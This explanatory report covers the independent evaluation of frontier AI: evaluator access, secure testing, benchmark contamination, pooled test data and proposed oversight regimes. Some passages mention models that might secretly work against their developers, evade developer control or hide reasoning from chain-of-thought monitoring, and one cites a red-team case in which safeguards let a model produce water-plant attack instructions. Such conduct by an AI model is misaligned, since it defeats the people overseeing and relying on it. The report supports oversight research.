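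OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the AI commentator thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its role is more like a contractor's than an auditor's.

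OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than most evaluators have had, but several researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say it is less than Altman promised. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so such an employee could not tell Apollo that a manager had ignored a safety rule without OpenAI finding out.

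OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Staff may still hesitate to speak to assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

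The commentary by thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, so a regulator there would most want evidence of compliance. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to what the two companies pledged. But both developers chose their evaluators and limited what the evaluators could see, and no US law requires either developer to invite them back.

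### Access that a law can compel

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request source code and access to the model through a software interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

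A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers more routine testing. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. The code does not specify what level of access to the model is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

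The Commission's powers matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate. They are less suited to the daily observation expected of embedded evaluators, since a formal request must state its purpose and the company has time to respond. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not reach a model that a developer uses only internally. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

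### New York's testing programme

New York State has scientists and computers for testing AI but little access to the companies. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists from across the state. They will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results, or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

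The scientists will use Empire AI, a computing centre that the state shares with universities and private donors. When New York set it up in 2024, the state was to provide $275 million and the founding institutions and private partners more than $125 million, according to EIN Presswire's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the partnership is now worth $500 million and that the testing programme can study only what companies disclose publicly.

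If that includes released products, the centre can still do useful work. Its scientists can try to make a chatbot reveal private data or give dangerous instructions, and a success would prove that the fault exists. Researchers who rely on public access also need no confidentiality agreement with the developer, so the company has no contractual right to redact their findings. The scientists would have white-box access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Empire AI's computers would help them examine these models.

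A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so extra computing power would not let the centre look inside it. The scientists could not test the model before release or compare it with a version without safeguards. If they failed to obtain dangerous instructions, they would not know whether the model was incapable of producing them or a filter had blocked them. They also could not check a company's account of its training or internal deployments. The programme therefore falls short even of AAL-1 for closed models.

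The RAISE Act will help the centre a little once it takes effect in January 2027. The centre could use developers' published safety frameworks to choose its tests, for example by attacking a safeguard that a company says is reliable. Developers will report serious incidents to the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. New York could make better use of its scientists by letting that office share confidential reports with them, but access to unreleased models would need a new law or the companies' consent.

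### Protecting the model and the test

Other industries have long let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", people who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the contents would give an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, along with secure rooms on company premises and monitored devices. Charnock and colleagues add background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Evaluators who work with classified information also need security clearances.

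Tiered disclosure limits who sees confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", so even its own staff see only part of what it holds.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. A developer that learns the questions can train its model on them, and a good score then means very little. On-site work increases this risk, because an evaluator that uses the developer's computers may reveal its methods. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests.

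A secure enclave could keep the developer's model and the evaluator's questions private during a test. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The chip then produces a signed record showing that it has loaded that program. Once both have checked the record, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

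OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, the partners had used it only on small systems that were not in production. The pilot therefore shows that the method can work, but not that it works on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient for large computations. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than open-ended testing, in which a person changes approach after each answer.

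### Developers' objections

The most serious fear is that someone will steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards. But evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, which can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site. Some risk remains, because researchers have shown that an outsider can sometimes use log-probabilities to work out details such as a model's size, and full access to its internals might let someone reconstruct more.

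Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developers' premises.

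Trade secrets are harder to protect, since evaluators who visit competing companies remember what they learned at each. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that disputes arise because the same information can be valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a new architecture made a model do more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text, monitoring its chain of thought would become less reliable, and an evaluator with no right to see the architecture might not learn why.

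Delay is also a problem. Twenty business days is a long time when rivals release new models every few months, and a developer may change its model so much in that time that the tested version no longer matches the released one. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact at each company and standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also note that log-probabilities can reduce the number of trials an evaluator needs. Embedded evaluators could save more time by starting during training, but they would still have to check the final version.

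These replies justify deep access under tight controls, but they don't settle what should happen when a company insists something is too secret to show. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor should count a refusal of access against the company unless the company adequately justifies it. A developer could then keep its model's architecture secret, but the auditor would decline to confirm any safety claim that depended on those details.

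## Where the test data come from

An evaluator with full access to a model still needs good questions to ask it. The phrase "data bottleneck" can refer to a shortage of difficult, unpublished material for testing models or to a shortage of new material for training them. Testing and training need many of the same experts and records, and easing one shortage can worsen the other. For example, once a developer has trained a model on a set of medical cases, those cases no longer make a fair test.

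### Why tests wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. It becomes less useful as models master it. Suppose two models take a 100-question test and answer the same 90 questions correctly. Only the other ten can separate them. If one model gets six of those right and the other gets four, their scores are 96 and 94, a gap that could easily be luck. Models can master a benchmark quickly. Esposito and Zhang note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its introduction.

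Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model may then repeat a memorised answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Developers can also tune a model to a test's format or scoring rules without seeing the exact questions.

Esposito and Zhang combine these effects in a formula for how well a question distinguishes the leading models:

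d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z is the question's exposure, from 0 if it has not leaked at all to 1 if it is fully exposed. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches ability and falls on either side, because a question that every model answers correctly, or that every model fails, does not show which is more able. An exposure of 0.5 halves a question's value. As models improve, c rises and harder questions become the most useful.

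The formula describes tests that rank models, but safety evaluators do not always need a ranking. If every leading model passes a test of whether it can explain how to make a particular toxin, evaluators have still learned something important. A test loses more of its value for safety when it can no longer rule out a danger. A developer might once have shown that its model was safe by citing a low score on a biology test. When models score highly on that test, the developer needs a harder one to show that they still could not help someone through a real laboratory project.

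### A coding benchmark that failed an audit

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the main tests of AI coding ability, shows how a respected benchmark can fail. It gives a model a real bug from an open-source project and runs automatic checks on the model's fix. Software developers screened its 500 problems before release.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had checks that rejected correct fixes. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In September Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

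The auditors chose problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 faulty problems make up more than 16 percent of the full set. Because faulty checks lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI had a commercial interest in how people measured its models, although other programmers can check the faults it described.

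### The shortage of experts

Replacing worn-out questions is expensive because few people can write hard ones. A question testing medical reasoning might describe a patient whose scans and blood results point to different diseases. The writer has to invent a realistic case, anticipate how a model might guess the answer without understanding it, and choose a diagnosis that other specialists would accept. Many good doctors know too little about AI models to do this well. Esposito and Zhang argue that hiring thousands of less expert writers would mostly produce more easy or medium-difficulty questions.

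The evidence offered for this argument comes from pay records at micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and evaluate AI models. The records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35 to 50 percent more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. Adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

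These figures suggest that expert judgment is scarce, but they don't show how much a good test costs. They come from a single company that sells this kind of labour, and the paper describing the data in detail is unpublished. They also mix training work with evaluation work. High pay might partly reflect how much developers are willing to spend, or compensate people for irregular contract work. If evaluators have to hire from the same pool as developers, CAISI will also have trouble matching private pay for the people who write its tests.

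### How businesses could pool their records

Businesses already hold test material that experts would need months to invent. A bank often learns within weeks which suspicious transfers were fraudulent, so its records contain the questions and many of the answers. Companies that use AI also pay staff to check its work, which produces new examples of its mistakes. Esposito and Zhang point out that each company does this separately, so many solve the same problem without sharing what they learn.

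A platform could pool this material. Suppose a hospital group contributes 400 past medication errors:

1. The hospital selects the cases from its incident records. Each one includes what staff knew at the time, the mistake they made and what happened to the patient.
2. Before any records leave the hospital, its staff remove names, shift dates and blur other details that could identify someone. A separate team then tries to work out who the patients were.
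3. Doctors and pharmacists turn each case into a task, such as checking a prescription against a patient's notes. Two of them grade sample answers independently, and the platform drops any task on which they cannot agree.
4. The platform gives developers 100 cases so that they can learn the format and fix obvious faults. It holds back the other 300 and uses only 100 of those in the first year.
5. Evaluators run the hidden cases on each model without letting its developer see them.
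6. The hospital receives detailed results for each type of error. Developers learn which kinds of task their models failed, and the public sees overall scores.

A bank could similarly contribute tasks in which a model reviews payment requests, some genuine and some from criminals impersonating a company's finance director. The bank would learn which models missed the fraud and which blocked too many honest customers.

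Splitting the cases also helps detect leaks. If a model scores 92 percent on the open cases and 70 percent on hidden cases of similar difficulty, its developer may have trained it on the open ones. The platform should then rely on the lower score. It would also need to replace the hidden cases after a few rounds of testing.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing the procedures around them. The platform would disclose who governs it, how it chooses experts, how it looks for leaks and when it retires old questions. This would help outsiders judge the platform, but without seeing the questions they could not find faulty ones the way OpenAI's auditors did. An independent reviewer should therefore be able to read the live questions, and the platform could publish them once it retires them.

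### Where pooling breaks down

Removing names does not guarantee confidentiality. A patient with a rare disease in a small town may be easy to recognise from a diagnosis and an approximate date. The hospital can remove more details, but that may make the test less realistic, because a model may need the patient's age, weight and other medicines to spot a dangerous dose. A bank has a similar problem, since a detailed record of a successful fraud could teach criminals how to repeat it.

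Incident records also create legal risks. A patient's lawyer might demand the hospital's file on a medication error, or use a poor test result to argue that the hospital should have stopped using a model. The hospital's lawyers may therefore advise it to contribute nothing. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 is a partial precedent. It gives companies liability, privacy and antitrust protections when they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and a 2026 draft bill called the Great American AI Act would renew it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). But these protections would not cover a hospital that shared medication errors, because those errors are not cybersecurity incidents.

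Contributors will tend to submit cases about their own losses. Banks, for example, have more reason to test whether a model catches fraud against them than whether it wrongly refuses loans. They may also leave out their most embarrassing mistakes. A model could therefore score well on the pooled test and still seriously harm customers. Esposito and Zhang warn that a company can distort a benchmark by influencing which questions go into it, and that the temptation grows as more money or regulatory approval depends on the result. The people who choose the final mix of tasks should be independent of both the developers and the largest contributors.

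Records may leak before the platform receives them. A hospital that contributes patient notes may already have entered them into a commercial AI model. If the developer's contract allows training on customers' data, the model may have learned from cases that the platform believes are secret. Contributors would need to check which records their AI suppliers have received. Records could also leak during testing when the model runs on its developer's servers, unless secure enclaves become practical for frontier models.

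Business tests also cannot replace tests for the most serious risks. Hospitals do not have large sets of records on AI-assisted biological attacks, and a bank's fraud cases would not show whether a model might evade its developer's control. Government specialists would still need to design tests for these risks, sometimes using classified information.

### Why each firm waits for another to pay

Suppose a shared test would cost $10 million to build and would save each of ten firms $3 million by helping them avoid unreliable models. Together the firms would gain $30 million, three times the test's cost, but a firm that built it alone would lose $7 million. If that firm published the results, the other nine would each gain $3 million without paying, which economists call free riding.

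If all ten firms shared the cost equally, each would pay $1 million and come out $2 million ahead. But each firm would do even better if the others paid. Three firms could not profitably build the test, because each would pay about $3.3 million for a benefit of $3 million. Four firms could build it for $2.5 million each and gain $500,000, but the other six would gain the full $3 million. Each firm would rather be one of the six, so all ten may wait and the test may never be built.

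In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer captures a fraction of a benchmark's value to society and therefore invests too little in it. In the ten-firm example that fraction is one tenth, and it would be smaller still if the example counted the patients and bank customers who would benefit from better models.

Membership fees are the simplest remedy. Each firm might pledge $1 million, due only if all ten sign up. That condition reassures firms that they won't be paying for everyone else, but it also lets any one firm block the plan by refusing. A lower threshold makes the plan easier to start but leaves more room for free riders. Fees also have to continue, since a benchmark needs new questions every year and a member could leave once the original test existed.

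The platform could instead restrict the results to contributors. A firm that expected a $3 million benefit would then have a good reason to pay a $1 million fee. But excluding others wastes some of the test's value. A small clinic that would gain $200,000 from the results could not justify the same fee, even though sharing the results with it would cost the platform almost nothing. Fees that rise with a firm's size would help. Hiding a serious fault from non-members would also be dangerous, so the platform should publish urgent warnings and reserve only the detailed analysis for contributors.

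If a government bought the test for everyone, no firm could free ride on another, and small clinics would have the same access as large hospital groups. Esposito and Zhang favour sustained public or quasi-public funding, with legal protection from the companies under evaluation. However, taxpayers would pay for a test that large businesses profit from, and the funding would depend on annual budget decisions. This one test would use up CAISI's entire annual budget.

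The best way to fund a test depends on who benefits from it. Banks can reasonably pay for fraud tests because effective tests save them money, but no group of customers has the same incentive to pay for tests of biological weapons risks, which benefit the whole population. Public money should go to those tests first. A platform could also use both private and public support, with businesses contributing fees and records and the government paying independent experts to fill the gaps.

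### Could training data buy oversight?

Developers may also run short of new training data. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training models on datasets roughly as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

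Progress would continue even if developers used up the stock of public text, since they can also train on private records, text that other models write, and tasks that a computer can grade automatically. But some useful knowledge is hard to find in public or generate artificially. A hospital's records, for example, show how thousands of patients responded to treatment. Such records may become more valuable to developers as new public text becomes scarce.

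Governments could tax the data that developers use, or they could offer developers data that is hard to get elsewhere if they accept oversight in return. For example, a health service might let a developer train on carefully protected records if independent evaluators could examine the finished model. A group of businesses could put the same condition in a licence for its data.

The data offered in exchange for testing have to be worth more to the developer than the testing costs. If a dataset is worth $50 million to a developer and testing would cost it $20 million in staff time and delay, it should accept. If a substitute would provide most of the same benefit, so that the dataset was worth only $10 million extra, it would refuse. A developer that feared what evaluators might find would also have more reason to refuse, and that is when outsiders most need to examine its model. The bargain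 could therefore supplement a legal duty to accept testing but would be a poor replacement for one.

Trading data for access to an AI model also creates new problems. Patients who agreed to share their records for medical research may object if their health service trades them. Some scientific data, particularly on viruses and other pathogens, could make a model more dangerous. The data owner would also have to set aside the test cases before handing over the rest, or the developer would be training the model on the same cases used to test it.

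### The testbed and public-data provisions

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a June draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, deals with both kinds of data. It would create a programme of testbeds and direct the government to improve public datasets. A bill from the Senate Commerce Committee defines a testbed as a physical or virtual facility equipped for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing.

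The Department of Energy and NIST would run the testbed programme with help from the National Science Foundation. It would bring together national laboratories, other public bodies and companies of all sizes. They would develop automated tests, look for ways to test with less computing power, and give priority to security problems. These include a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself and its potential to contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Some of the work could use classified facilities. Developers could volunteer their models for testing, but the programme could not compel them.

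The draft partly addresses the confidentiality problem. If a company marked information as confidential, the public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Only the company and the programme's staff could see it, although the agencies could release combined results with identifying details removed. This might reassure a bank, but an evaluator outside the programme's staff apparently could not read the bank's original cases, which would make independent checking harder. The programme would end after seven years, and the testbed sections provide no money of their own. National laboratories would normally have to be reimbursed for the resources they supplied.

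The draft would require the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to list priorities for creating or improving federal datasets for training and evaluating AI. The office would have to identify 20 datasets from federally funded research, favouring data that private companies are unlikely to produce without public support. It would also have to consider whether releasing a dataset could threaten national security.

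These datasets could help developers and researchers, but they would make poor hidden tests because anyone could train on them. The draft also requires nothing in return, so a developer could use the data while refusing to let evaluators examine its models. One provision calls for recommendations on secure computing environments where users could work with restricted federal data. The government could make outside testing a condition of access to those environments, but the draft does not propose this.

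Two other parts of the draft would help supply tests or data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes prizes and grants for new benchmarks, which would measure how well AI can automate or assist with jobs rather than how safe it is. The draft would also create a national research resource to provide datasets and computing power to researchers, public bodies and small companies. This would help independent scientists but give the government little leverage over the largest developers.

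The draft met immediate resistance, mainly because it would temporarily override state laws on developing AI models. Trahan described it as an opening bid, but the leaders of a House commission on AI rejected it as a basis for discussion (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

In July the two sponsors introduced its rules on safety reports and audits separately as the FRONTIER Act. The announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention testbeds or public datasets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require private assessors seeking a federal licence to explain how their benchmarks would keep pace with new models. The government would have to revoke a licence if advances in technology made the assessor's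 methods obsolete. This would give assessors a strong reason to replace old tests, but the new ones would still need funding.

Congress has made little progress with any of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan had not published the full text of her revised FRONTIER Act by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

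Obernolte still hoped the House would pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill the newspaper describes would give CAISI $100 million a year through 2029, matching the June draft. Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one is enacted by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce the testbed and public-data plans.

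## Who evaluates, who decides, and what follows a failed test

An evaluator with access to a model and good questions to ask it can produce a finding. Someone then has to decide whether the finding is serious enough to delay a release, and someone has to resolve the dispute if the developer disagrees.

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and has spent $30 billion on AI over the past three years. It has used 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which it gives to testers on May 1 and plans to release on June 1. By May 25, the testers have asked the model 50 times for an attack on a water-treatment plant's control software. The safeguards block 47 of the requests, but the other three produce working instructions, and the testers judge that the model has failed. The developer replies that it will monitor customers' accounts for suspicious behaviour and that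 a month's delay would let a rival take the market.

What follows a failed test depends on who runs the oversight system, and proposals differ on who that should be. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the testing to a government agency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers an industry body under a government supervisor. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, relies on government-licensed private assessors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would divide the work among several institutions.

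| Design | Who tests | Whose standard | Deadline | Who can stop a release | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | CAISI | CAISI's, developed with industry | Set by law; a late test does not hold up the release | Only the developer | Nobody, as findings do not bind |
| Self-regulatory organization | The organization's staff | Rules it writes and its supervisor approves | Not specified | The organization or its supervisor | Its board, then the supervisor, then a federal court |
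| Licensed assessors | A licensed firm that the developer hires | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A report at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | An administrative hearing, then federal courts |
| Separate functions | Public-interest institutions | A body that takes no industry money | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### A government agency that tests but cannot block

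Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would first build up CAISI's staff and budget and then require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend fixes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it would still decide whether to release the model. On June 1 the hypothetical developer could disclose that testers had beaten its safeguards in three of 50 attempts, describe its plan to monitor accounts, and put the model on sale.

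The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology.

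Suppose CAISI had three teams, each able to finish one evaluation within a 30-day deadline. It could handle 36 models a year if they arrived evenly. But if five developers each submitted a model in the same month, two would reach the market untested. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit when the queue was longest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. That would remove most of the advantage of submitting when the queue is long, but it would delay some harmless models.

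OpenAI defends the lack of a veto by arguing that a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than one gatekeeper. It also wants developers to be able to keep improving models through frequent releases. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers, and the restrictions of June 2026 show why a company might fear one. But disclosure cannot prevent a release that CAISI has warned against, and suing a developer after a water supply has been poisoned does not undo the harm. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harms, but as Khan notes, it does not propose a standard of care by which a court could judge them.

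Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI published its own. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under this regime, the water-plant finding could keep the hypothetical model off the market. But a faulty test could cost a company months of sales, so the government would need better tests and a fair appeals process.

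Even without a veto, developers could gain influence over CAISI by helping to design its methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Developers would also supply some of the measurements. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Since CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

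### An industry body under a government supervisor

Congress has used self-regulatory organizations for securities brokers, futures trading, electricity grids and horse racing. Thomas proposed one for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

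In Google's version, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Thomas complains that the proposals do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a result, and his own design specifies much of this.

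The hypothetical developer would have to join Thomas's organization because its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Technical staff would write the tests, and separate enforcement staff would run them. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass. The water-plant result would delay the June 1 release while staff and the developer tried to agree on a remedy, such as a stronger filter and another round of tests. If they could not agree, the organization would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal the decision to the organization's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

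Thomas does not specify whether the developer could sell the model during those appeals. If it could not, and each of the three appeals took two months, it would wait half a year, by which time its model might no longer be at the frontier. It would probably accept the stronger filter instead, even if it thought the finding was wrong. If sales were allowed during the appeals, a developer with good lawyers could bypass the test simply by appealing. A short deadline for deciding the first appeal would reduce both problems.

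#### Capture and the board

An industry that writes its own rules may make them too lenient. Thomas's main safeguard against this is a board with two or three more independent governors than industry governors. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no seat would belong to a particular developer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a public majority can still come to favour industry as its members acquire new interests. Steele, drawing on past financial crises, would limit industry bodies to a narrow role for similar reasons.

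The appointment process could make that drift worse. In Thomas's design, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent governors and the industry governors. He wants governors whom companies respect, and he suggests people with the temperament of an activist investor over the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind. But on a board with ten industry governors, five of them could block a tough candidate by withholding support.

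Thomas also relies on competition between members. Each safety rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company should want it enforced against its rivals. But all of them may save money under a weak rule, so Thomas would let the supervisor request a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the organization's response is inadequate. The supervisor could also enforce rules directly against members and punish the organization for neglecting its duties.

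These powers would work only if the supervisor had enough experts to recognise a weak rule. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire $10 million appropriation would pay for about ten. He thinks Congress would never let civil servants earn that much, which is his main practical reason for using a private body. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund that body.

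Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would meet in a committee with direct access to the organization's board. The organization could license the officers who sign off on evaluations. An officer who approved the water-plant safeguards against the evidence might then lose a credential they need for their next job. The licence would give safety staff a reason to resist pressure from their employer, although the employer would still pay their salaries.

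#### Who may enter

Members pay for compliance and vote on the rules, so established companies could try to set the membership threshold in their own favour. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor set the threshold and eventually replace the count of computing operations with a test of what models can do. He wants new developers to be members so that they can vote, and he argues that taking part costs little compared with training a frontier model.

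Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. If the hypothetical developer were Chinese and ran the model on its own servers, American cloud companies could not offer access until the organization had certified the version sold in the United States. For a model that anyone can download, the American business deploying it would have to comply. The supervisor could test such models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still reach a blocked model, so the rules would work better on businesses than on individuals.

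#### Political control and the constitution

Thomas expects any supervising agency to follow the president's wishes, because the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He therefore chooses a supervisor for its expertise. The SEC, which the Bessent plan names, knows how to oversee self-regulatory organizations but cannot judge a test for biological weapons. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI's evaluation staff and keep it in the Commerce Department but separate it from NIST.

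Thomas relies on the organization's board to keep it independent. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But the supervisor would still approve the organization's budget and rules and could veto new governors, so a hostile administration could pressure the board. Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules to subjects listed in the law and would require public comment, written reasons and court review. The government did not have to give developers any of these protections when it restricted their models in June.

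The Constitution makes it hard to reduce the supervisor's role much further. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organization's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the government must also be able to change them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law empowering the national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the authority's rules. Congress then gave the commission that power.

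Courts have also limited private enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI organization that banned a model on its own authority might face a similar legal challenge. A quick review by the supervisor would help address that challenge, but a supervisor that reviewed every contested ban would need to understand the tests almost as well as the organization does.

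Only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with protection from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy only models that met standards CAISI had approved. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing has no such backing so far. It could publish a bad result for the hypothetical model, but it could stop the release only if the developer had agreed to obey it.

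### Private assessors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would place different duties on three sizes of developer. Any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by its release and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it followed the framework.

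The strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. The hypothetical developer falls in this group.

These thresholds partly address Khan's worry about OpenAI's plan, that compulsory tests would burden start-ups trying to reach the frontier. They are also higher than those in the sponsors' first draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June version would have required licensed auditors for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed an auditor under that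 draft but would not under the bill.

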